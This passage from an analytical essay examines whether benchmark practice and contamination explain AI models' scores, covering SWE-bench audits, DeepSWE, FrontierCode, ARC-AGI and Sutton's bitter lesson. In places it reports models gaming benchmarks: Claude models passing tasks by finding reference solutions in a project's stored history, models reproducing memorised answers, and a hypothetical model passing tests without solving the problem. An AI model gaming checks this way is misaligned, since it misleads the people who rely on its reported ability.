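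In their controlled experiment, they trained language models with about 0.6 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 1.2 trillion tokens. One model had varied data throughout. For a second, they replaced the first half of the data with a tenth of it repeated ten times. For a third, a language model rewrote the first half in simpler and more common words and converted all program code to JavaScript. The second and third models then trained on the same varied second half as the first. A fourth had varied data throughout but a different learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model.

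Zou and colleagues use repetition and simpler wording as stand-ins for two likely side effects of practice for a benchmark, not for the practice itself. They report only statistics about these models' parameters, not test scores. One of these statistics is the share of parameter matrices whose values follow a pattern that researchers associate with good training. At the end of training, this share was 78.6% with varied data, 81.3% after repetition and 77.2% after rewriting. The different learning rate had a much larger effect, lowering the share to 61.2%. Some layers of the rewritten-data model also stayed irregular, which Zou and colleagues take as a sign of lasting damage.

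Another of their experiments gives reason to doubt that this statistic tracks ability. When they removed repeated instructions from the training data of a model that handles images and text, the share of well-formed matrices fell from 61.6% to 58.9%, but average scores rose in four of five groups of benchmarks.

For broader performance, they compare three published models for images and text, each with about 4 billion parameters. AndesVL scored highest on DocVQA, which tests reading documents, with 96.0 against 95.3 for Qwen3-VL and 92.4 for InternVL3.5. On MathVision, which tests mathematics with pictures, AndesVL scored 27.1 against 51.6 for Qwen3-VL and 54.4 for InternVL3.5. One would expect such uneven scores from narrow training, but the models come from different developers and differ in many other ways. InternVL3.5's parameters had also changed about as little from those of the original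 language model as AndesVL's had, so limited change inside the model can't by itself explain AndesVL's poor mathematics score. The comparison therefore leaves open whether benchmark practice reduces broader ability. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on the two kinds of data and compare their scores on unrelated tasks.

### What remains of the effect of size

Comparing a large new model with a small old one doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of practice. The equal-practice experiments suggest that practice accounts for much of the difference between generations. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models equal practice, the apparent progress since November 2023, measured as the best score for a given amount of computation, shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

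The effect of scale remains after correcting for practice, and it is easier to see. A simple curve based on computation explained 63% of the variation in the older models' MMLU scores before practice and 95% after 64,000 practice questions. In the 24-benchmark study, the main factor behind the scores after practice also rose with pretraining computation.

Another team, Zhang and colleagues, found similar evidence in their work on attainable leaderboard scores. Base models trained with more computation often scored lower than ones trained with less, but the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently. This is partly because taking the best of many models evens out individual failures. The gain from post-training also varied by task. Base models were already close to the best attainable scores on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on MATH Lvl 5 and instruction following.

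Scale in these results means training computation, which depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did about as well as Llama 2 with 70 billion because its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, and so used a similar amount of computation. The comparison of generations includes models only up to 70 billion parameters and mid-2024, and the rankings include models only up to 14 billion parameters.

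Larger models may do better on a future benchmark that offers no practice, both because they have more ability and because they may need less preparation to show it. Among the older models, the larger ones could already handle MMLU's multiple-choice format, while smaller ones needed thousands of examples first. But larger models usually train on more text, which may contain more exam-style questions, so some of this apparent flexibility could come from earlier practice.

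## Benchmarks that ask for new kinds of work

Fresh arithmetic problems and altered answer formats leave the basic task unchanged, but successive software engineering benchmarks have changed it. Early ones required small repairs and gave detailed instructions. Later ones require large additions described in a few lines, or code that a project's owners would accept. Many of these benchmarks also had faults, which makes it harder to interpret a fall in scores from one to the next.

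### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with a report of a bug or missing feature that programmers have since dealt with. The model gets the report and the earlier code, and has to fix the bug or add the feature. Hidden tests then check whether the change works and whether the rest of the program still works. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

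Developers quoted scores on this version until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped doing so and advised others to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Many tests were too narrow. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

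Those 82 or so faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers the benchmark's error rate relatively low. This conflicts less with OpenAI's audit than it seems to, because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty.

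OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem's wording for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that a later version of the software had introduced, and the hidden tests required that parameter. Contamination can therefore raise a score above what a capable programmer could reach without prior knowledge of the problems.

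### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer and come from both public and private projects. Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

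If so, the sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these were easy to pass because their tests checked too little, which the engineers gave as the main fault in 9.4% of all the benchmark's tasks. On others, the model may have guessed a hidden requirement or known it from training.

Repairs to Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks described earlier, show how much a faulty task can distort results. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares average pass rates before and after one round of changes. The rate on one task rose from 5.0% to 69.2%, and on another from 5.0% to 80.0%. On a third it fell from 53.3% to 36.7%, because the old grader accepted wrong answers. A model may therefore do poorly on a new benchmark because the benchmark is faulty.

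### DeepSWE

In May 2026 the startup Datacurve released DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, the tasks are written from scratch and their solutions never went into the public projects. The models Datacurve tested at launch could have trained on the projects but not on the answers, so DeepSWE was a future benchmark for them.

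It also requires more work. VentureBeat reports that the reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 in SWE-bench Pro, although the instructions are less than half as long. All models work through the same simple program for running commands. The launch scores were:

| Model | DeepSWE, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% |
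| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro. All the models had scored within about 30 points of each other on that benchmark, so GPT-5.5 had scored at most about 69%. GPT-5.5's score therefore held steady or rose, while Haiku's fell sharply.

Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, and version 4.5 was several months older than the leaders, so this comparison mixes size with age. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini are a better pair because they belong to the same generation. The 32-point gap between them suggests that size matters a great deal on this kind of work. But OpenAI doesn't publish either model's parameter count, and it may also have trained the two differently.

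Task length could explain Haiku's fall even if familiarity had no effect. Suppose a solution consists of equal parts, and a model gets each part right independently of the others. A model that completes 39% of tasks of one length would then complete 0.39^5.5, or about 0.6%, of tasks 5.5 times as long. The same calculation predicts at most 13% for GPT-5.5, which actually scored 70%, so length can't be the whole explanation.

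Faulty grading may explain the rest. Datacurve took 30 tasks from each benchmark and had a language model check whether the attempts really solved them. SWE-bench Pro's tests had rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Such errors narrow the gap between models' scores, because a strong model has more correct solutions that might be rejected and a weak one has more wrong solutions that might be accepted. If GPT-5.5 could really solve about 93% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the calculation above would predict 67% on DeepSWE, close to the actual result. This is only an illustration, but it means that longer tasks and better grading could produce the whole pattern even if no model had been familiar with SWE-bench Pro.

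Familiarity may still have helped, because SWE-bench Pro's tasks come from published code. The Claude models also passed some tasks by finding the reference solution in the project's stored history.

Datacurve has a commercial interest in these results. It sells training data for coding models, and the conference site AI Engineer (2026) describes evaluation as part of that business. The company gains if developers believe that older benchmarks hid serious weaknesses. Datacurve published its tasks, the models' attempts and the grading program, so others can check the results, but later developers can also train on the tasks.

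Scores have since moved closer together. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) listed these scores on DeepSWE 1.1: 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.0% for SWE-2, 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 68.5% for Kimi K3, 67.5% for Grok 4.6 and 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Since May, the best score had risen by only four points, while Moonshot's Kimi models had gone from 24% to 68.5%. DeepSWE was already public while Cognition was training SWE-2, and probably while some of the other companies were finishing their models, so it is no longer a future benchmark for every model listed.

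Cognition's table also shows how little we can learn from a test once models score near its maximum. These six models scored between 88.3% and 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and SWE-2 came first. On Terminal-Bench 4, whose maintainers had removed the easy tasks, they scored between 20.3% and 57.9%, and SWE-2 came fourth with 27.3%.

### Small changes to familiar tasks

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench in October 2026 to test whether models that do well on DeepSWE can adapt when the tasks change. They altered the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and adjusted the tests to match. One kind of change requires all filenames to be lowercase. Scores fell sharply for many models.

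*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin et al.) repeated the comparison with two recent models, running both versions of the 89 tasks with the same software.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Kimi has the larger gap but also the higher score on the altered tasks. Its lead shrinks from 8 points to 5.5, so at most a small part of the lead depended on the tasks being familiar. With only 89 tasks, the choice of tasks alone can move a score by about five points either way, so neither the difference in gaps nor Kimi's remaining lead is certain.

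Qin and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the benchmark. The altered tasks may also be harder, since an extra requirement gives a model another way to fail. Testing models that finished training before May 2026 on both versions would help to distinguish these explanations. If they lost as many points as the newer models, difficulty would be the more likely explanation. The two models still solved more than three-fifths of the altered tasks, and Kimi did so despite having recalled hidden test rules from a different benchmark.

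### Code that a maintainer would accept

A program can pass its tests and still be badly written. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether other people can understand and extend the code.

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how far the two standards differ. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The projects had accepted all 47 human solutions, but the reviewers approved only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

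After this correction, approval rates were on average 24 points lower than the automated test scores. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been accepted, for reasons ranging from poor style to failure to fix the reported problem. METR points out that the models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers can respond to a reviewer's comments. It adds that better prompting might remove many of the faults.

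Newer models also did better by the maintainers' standard. Their approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but METR considers the evidence for this difference weak, and it was not statistically significant among models that were leading when released. The improvement on SWE-bench Verified therefore came from more than satisfying faulty tests. Contamination could still explain part of it, because a maintainer would probably also accept a memorised copy of the original repair.

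In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) turned the maintainers' standard into a benchmark. They work for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed criteria for judging solutions. Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Programs check some criteria and language models judge others.

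In one task, the model has to change a program so that every warning it prints goes through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of long warnings and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was the same, but a later change to the function would have affected only the first line of those warnings. The maintainer had made this flaw grounds for rejecting the code.

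The change of standard also changed which model came first. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 led 70% to 58%, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Both results could be right, and a buyer who wants working code quickly could reasonably choose a different model from one who has to maintain the code for ten years.

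### From FrontierCode 1.1 to 2.0

In October 2026 Cognition released a harder version of FrontierCode. Compared with version 1.1, the tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists elsewhere, a good solution should fix both.

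| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

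The ranking was fairly stable. Only four of the 28 pairs of models changed order (Kendall's τ = 0.71). But the distance between the best and worst scores grew from 11 points on version 1.1 to 28 points on version 2.0. The models with the best new scores also had the smallest gaps, unlike on MaxxBench.

GPT-6 Astra and SWE-2 were three points apart on the old version and 19 apart on the new one. If every task had become harder by the same amount, models with similar old scores would have dropped by similar amounts. Direct contamination probably doesn't explain the wider gap, since Cognition kept the original tasks private. But Cognition offered the evaluation to other developers, so some may have used its scores to choose between versions of their models. The new version may also depend more on skills that the old one hardly tested, such as noticing unwritten requirements.

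Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 more post-training, so both models have 2.8 trillion parameters and the difference between them comes from that training. SWE-2 scored 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 points higher on version 2.0, which did not yet exist when SWE-2 came out in September. The whole gain therefore carried over to a future benchmark. Compared with other companies' models, however, SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth. Cognition also made both benchmarks, so its training material may have resembled the new tasks more than an outsider's would.

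Gains don't always carry over this well. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites work by Shibaev and colleagues in which optimising a model for one coding benchmark brought only limited improvement on others. The paper suggests comparing the kinds of code change that different benchmarks require, but does not claim that these differences explain why the improvement was limited.

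Some new benchmarks are so hard that models' scores barely differ. In ProgramBench, a model gets a program that it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation, and must write another that behaves the same way. When DeepLearning.AI described the benchmark in mid-2026, no model had fully reproduced any of the 200 programs. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

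### The ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark on which preparation was meant to help little. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one does not give the answer to another.

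GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 75.7%. It solved 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation per puzzle.

ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, had a second version ready by March 2025. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that progress on the first version had created a need for a harder test that could measure ability more finely. The new puzzles still use grids, but they often combine several rules or use a rule that depends on context. The foundation tested the puzzles on people and kept only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

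ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human players.

| Version | New requirement | Around release | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | infer a rule from a few examples | 0% (GPT-3) | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) |
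| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | combine rules and apply them in context | 0% for ordinary language models, single figures for reasoning models | 85.0% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | discover the rules and aim of a game | below 1% | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |

The 85.0% comes from TAAFT's *AI benchmarks*, a website that collects published scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 99.9% and calls ARC-AGI-3 saturated, meaning the test can no longer show much improvement. The first version of ARC-AGI took five years to reach its later result, the second about a year, and the third less than six months.

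### Chollet's argument about scale

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence. Developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a known task if they supply enough knowledge or training data, so a high level of skill doesn't by itself show intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights in his full formula, each task that a system learns contributes roughly

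generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. Priors are the knowledge built into the system, and experience is the practice it has had. A system that reaches the same skill with half the priors and experience therefore gets twice the credit.

On this view, training a larger model on more text makes it good at more of the tasks people have written about but leaves it weak at really new ones. Scale alone would then never be enough, because the training data will never cover every task. Chollet thinks a system also needs a way to adapt to a new task while working on it.

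The first part of this argument fits the record well. Each version of ARC-AGI was nearly unsolvable for the best models of its time, even though they did well on older tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but was among the models below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The efficiency-based scoring makes the third version look harder than it is, since a player who finishes a game slowly can still get a very low score. Even so, success on the second version barely helped predict the result on the third. Scores so close to zero also can't show whether larger models were nearer to a solution than smaller ones.

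Some evidence also supports the claim that pretraining scale was insufficient. Much larger training runs between 2020 and 2024 raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 by only about five points, and the large gain came with o3, a model that reasoned at length. Chollet argued at the time that using more computation on GPT-4 would not have produced o3's result. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the o3 preview had trained on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and GPT-4o may not have had the same preparation. This was legitimate training on the test task, since ARC Prize provides those puzzles for practice and uses different ones for the test.

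If "scale alone" means only more pretraining, the results support Chollet. But post-training with rewards also uses computation for training, and developers have increased it greatly since 2024. The extra computation that o3 used on each puzzle is not part of scale as defined here, but using it is also a general method that improves with more resources. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that a bigger text predictor would be enough, but much weaker evidence against the idea that more computation, used in several ways, would be.

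The later results rule out the stronger claim that systems built on large language models cannot learn to solve such tasks at all. GPT-6 Astra could hardly have scored 99.9% on the games by recalling grid puzzles. But ARC-AGI-3 was public for months before Astra's release, so its developers could prepare it using similar games, and the result doesn't show how Astra would do on an unfamiliar kind of test. The shrinking delays between versions are similarly ambiguous, because models may be adapting better to new tasks or developers may be getting faster at preparing models for each new test. Astra's first score on a fourth version, with no time for preparation, would be better evidence of how well it adapts than any further result on the first three.

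### Work that was never a benchmark

Companies can avoid much of the uncertainty about preparation by testing models on their own unpublished work. For Real-SWE, a small test from September 2026, Specific Labs licensed private code from businesses and set ten tasks, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes (*Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, well below its 67.4% on DeepSWE. Ten tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but neither the code nor the solutions were on the public internet.

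Epoch AI similarly tested six models on its own research and office work in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly equal on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On the work tasks, which were graded by hand, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

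A tie on the index can hide differences in particular subjects, as the scores of these models' predecessors show. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software. Strength in one subject can raise a model's average despite weakness in another, but that doesn't help an employer whose work depends on the weak subject. Epoch's tasks may have required abilities that count for little in the index. They may also have suited Claude's style of work, and an organisation with different tasks could find a smaller difference, or one that favours the other model.

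A high average on short questions can also hide unreliability on longer work. A model that gets 99% of easy steps right, with errors occurring at random, would complete a 50-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. If one mistake can spoil the job, an employer who wants the model to work unsupervised needs to know how consistently it succeeds as well as its average score.

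## The bitter lesson, premise by premise

The LessWrong reader wondered whether the "bitter lesson" could explain why larger models do well on future benchmarks. The phrase comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which use more computation win in the end, "by a large margin". His argument is narrower than the claim some people take from it, that models only need to be bigger.

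### Four cases and three premises

In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through a vast number of possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use people's understanding of the game, and they complained that brute force was not a general strategy. Programs had similar success at Go about 20 years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves.

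The tasks in Sutton's other two cases, speech recognition and image recognition, involve no opponent. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, some teams used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to teams using statistical methods that needed much more computation. In image recognition, researchers used to design the features that a program should look for, such as edges. Neural networks that learn their own features have replaced those programs.

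Sutton explains the pattern by the length of a research project. During one project the available computation hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to get better results. Over a somewhat longer period much more computation becomes available, and a method that can use it pulls ahead. The argument has three premises:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so researchers will later have far more of it.
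2. Search and learning can keep turning extra computation into better results.
3. Human knowledge built into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off and the knowledge gets in the way.

The conclusion is hard to refute because it has no deadline. A general method may still overtake a hand-built system that leads today. Sutton also chose cases whose outcome he knew. A fairer test would include fields in which researchers tried general methods without success.

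### Cheaper computation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the following week in *A Better Lesson*. One of his objections is that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computation on a chip, is slowing. He cites computer architects who say the doubling time is going from one year to twenty. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton still assumed a doubling every 18 months, which means about hundredfold growth in ten years. With the twenty-year doubling time Brooks cites, computation would grow by only about 40% in ten years.

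However, Sutton's premise is about the price of computation. Specialised chips, for example, can lower that price even if single chips improve slowly. Brooks replies that a specialised chip suits only certain kinds of network, so new problems may need new hardware. Developers can also spend more. A February 2026 article on the economics site Econlib compares current investment in AI to the Manhattan Project and notes that private investment in the United States could exceed $100 billion a year. Language-model developers have therefore had far more computation since 2019, and the argument depends on that increase. But budgets can't keep doubling for decades, so over a long period the premise still depends on falling prices.

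Brooks also thinks researchers should compare methods by their total cost, including electricity and human work. By that standard, the method with the best score can be the wrong choice. According to *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (Breunig, 2025), OpenAI reportedly spent about $30,000 per task on o3's record ARC-AGI-1 result. ARC Prize has since added the cost per task to its leaderboard.

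### What search and learning need

Extra computation helps a learning system only if the system has something more to learn from. A chess program can keep producing new games by playing against itself, and the rules determine who won. Anna Rogers argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) that this makes games a poor guide to language. Language models learn from text that people have to write, and developers can use only the text that exists. The scaling laws described earlier don't remove this difficulty, because developers usually increase data along with parameters.

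The premise therefore holds for language models as long as developers can find more useful text or some other source of feedback. Mathematics and programming have such a source because a program can check the answers, but negotiation and management mostly lack one.

Chess itself has produced an apparent counterexample. The program Leela learned from the rules alone by playing an enormous number of games. Its rival Stockfish searched efficiently but evaluated positions by criteria that people had written. Breunig says that Stockfish's developers borrowed Leela's learning techniques, trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest, and used it to guide their search. Stockfish then beat Leela and has stayed ahead.

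Stockfish's success is evidence against the idea that bigger networks always win, but hardly against what Sutton wrote. Breunig concludes that the winners rejected scale, and they did reject a larger network. But they also replaced human judgement with learning and relied on search, the method behind Sutton's first case.

### Built-in knowledge

Brooks's main objection is that AI still relies on human knowledge. The networks that transformed image recognition were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filter at every position in a picture. A network that learns to recognise a cat in one corner can therefore recognise it in another. People designed this feature into the networks, and Brooks estimates that making a network learn it from examples would increase the computation by many orders of magnitude.

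Brooks finds more human knowledge in the training data. Pieces of tape on a stop sign led one network for self-driving cars to read it as a 45 mph sign. Brooks says people wouldn't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red. A bigger training set might correct it, but people would have to collect and label the pictures, which he regards as another way of building in human knowledge.

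Sutton can accept the point about convolution, and his essay mentions that modern networks use it. He told Sequoia Capital that AI needs sophisticated algorithms, as long as they scale with computation. A reader commenting on Brooks's post suggests that good built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution meets this standard because objects can appear anywhere in a picture. A hand-written list of important features does not if it leaves out the best ones.

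This reply works less well for labels, because people have to spend more time to label another million pictures, and cheaper chips don't shorten that work. Sutton later made much the same complaint about language models.

The evidence that built-in knowledge holds systems back is also weaker than the evidence that its benefit shrinks. The Go program AlphaGo started from records of human games, while its stronger successor, AlphaZero, learned only by playing itself. But AlphaGo already played better than any human, as Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). On his reading, human data stops helping much at large scale but needn't do harm. Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge holds systems back rests partly on how researchers behave. He concedes that human knowledge and computation could in principle work together, but says that researchers who spend time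 on one neglect the other and become attached to their choice.

### The objective that Sutton takes as given

In each of Sutton's cases, researchers had a clear measure of success and compared ways of reaching it. The notation from the first section, with M for the measured value and G for the true one, shows what this leaves out. Let s(C) be the system that a general method produces with computation C, and h(C) the one that built-in knowledge produces. For a large enough C, Sutton's claim is

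M(s(C)) > M(h(C))

If the measure is the goal (M = G), the general method is also better at what people want. In chess, for example, the goal is to win by the rules, and how a program finds its moves doesn't matter. If M and G differ, the inequality implies nothing about G. Sutton's claim would still be true even if the general method were worse at the real task, or got worse at it as C grew.

Katherine Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, argues that researchers used chess as a proxy for humanlike thinking because they thought a machine couldn't master the game without it. The program that beat Kasparov won without thinking as people do, so the researchers whose approach lost had a better case than Sutton allows. In Bailey's second example, Facebook researchers wanted programs to learn to communicate in English by bargaining over objects. The programs got better at bargaining but stopped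 using coherent English.

Bailey considers the measure and the goal well aligned in speech and image recognition. That is broadly fair, although an image classifier can score well by recognising cows from the grass around them.

Sutton leaves the choice of objective to others. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what a general learning system should be rewarded for, and he replied that the reward function is "arbitrary". For a chess program it is winning, and for a squirrel it may involve getting nuts. He does suggest adding a reward for understanding the environment better. But a developer can't use a theory of how to pursue any given reward to judge whether a benchmark rewards the right thing.

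### Does the lesson favour broad training?

With further assumptions, one can still use the lesson to predict benchmark performance. One argument treats preparation for a particular benchmark as a form of built-in knowledge, because developers choose training material to suit what they know is on the test. If built-in knowledge is less effective in the long run, a model with a broad training objective and more computation should do better on later benchmarks.

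Rogers's ICLR Blogposts essay supports the comparison. Researchers once wrote hundreds of language patterns by hand. Rogers thinks developers who choose training data by its effect on benchmark scores are doing much the same thing, except that they collect hundreds of examples of each pattern instead of writing it down.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sees the same problem in post-training. He told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), that pretraining used all the available text, so nobody had to choose. In post-training, people have to design tasks, and he suspects they take ideas from the benchmarks they want their model to look good on. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. But that student evidently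 started with more talent, so the analogy doesn't show that long practice harmed the first.

The argument needs two more premises. The first is that preparation for benchmarks will continue to depend on human work. If a developer can generate practice tasks automatically and train on ever more of them, the preparation is itself learning at scale, however narrow the tasks. The second is that the later benchmark depends on abilities that broad training develops, which the bitter lesson can't guarantee for any particular test.

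An economic model by Joshua Gans, described by Econlib, shows how an AI system can improve on average and still be unreliable where people use it. Gans represents what the system knows as points in a landscape, with unreliable gaps between them. Greater scale adds points and shrinks the average gap, but the gaps remain uneven, and users are more likely to land in a large one. Suppose there are two gaps, of lengths 1 and 9. The average length is 5, but 90% of randomly placed questions fall in the longer gap, so the average gap a user meets is 8.2. Adding a point in the middle of each gap halves both averages, so users still meet gaps that are 64% longer than average. Similarly, a future benchmark can test an area where a generally better AI model is weak.

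The evidence partly supports this argument. Once older models had equal practice, pretraining computation explained nearly all the variation in their MMLU scores, which fits the argument. But the post-training that turned Kimi K3 into the coding model SWE-2 was specialised, and its full gain carried over to a newer coding benchmark.

Specialised preparation can also outperform general methods for a while, as Sutton expects. Breunig describes a network with 27 million parameters that was trained on 1,000 ARC puzzles. Its developers reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than some general models many times larger, although nobody had verified the score when Breunig wrote. The bitter lesson concerns the long run, so it may not hold for a benchmark released in six months.

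### Does more computation make a flawed proxy worse?

The other argument is that more computation increases optimisation pressure, because developers can train harder for a high score or select from more candidates. Any difference between the proxy and the goal should then matter more. For example, a weak coding model rewarded for passing tests may only be able to write ordinary code, while a stronger one might find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem.

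This conclusion doesn't follow from growth in computation alone. It also requires developers to spend the additional computation on raising that particular proxy, rather than on more varied text or better checks. There must be a way to raise the proxy without serving the goal, training must be able to find and reinforce it, and the flaw must remain unrepaired in the meantime. Chess has no such flaw, so more optimization just produces better chess. Reward models do have such flaws, and experiments have measured how much one can optimize against them before the real result declines.

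Pressure on a benchmark can also rise with almost no computation. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel suggested that the real reward hackers are human researchers who focus too much on benchmarks. A team that picks one of ten finished models by its score on a single test is optimising for that test, so we can't measure the pressure on a benchmark by the size of a training run.

Both arguments can apply to the same model. Broad pretraining may improve its results on future benchmarks, while heavy post-training on a flawed reward makes it worse at some of the work the reward was meant to represent.

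### Are language models an example?

Language models look like an obvious success for the bitter lesson. Andrej Karpathy (2025) writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* that researchers at the leading companies routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning it will benefit from added computation, and that they assume language models are.

Sutton is less sure. He told Patel that language models clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case in which a method that relied on human knowledge was eventually surpassed. By 2026 he was calling them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They scaled enormously by learning from the internet, but it contains a finite amount of data.

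Rogers asks whose knowledge the lesson is about. Sutton criticises researchers for building in their own understanding of a problem. Language models contain little of that, but they depend on the knowledge of the millions of people who wrote their training text. They are therefore an example of the lesson only if it is about researchers' knowledge rather than human knowledge in general.

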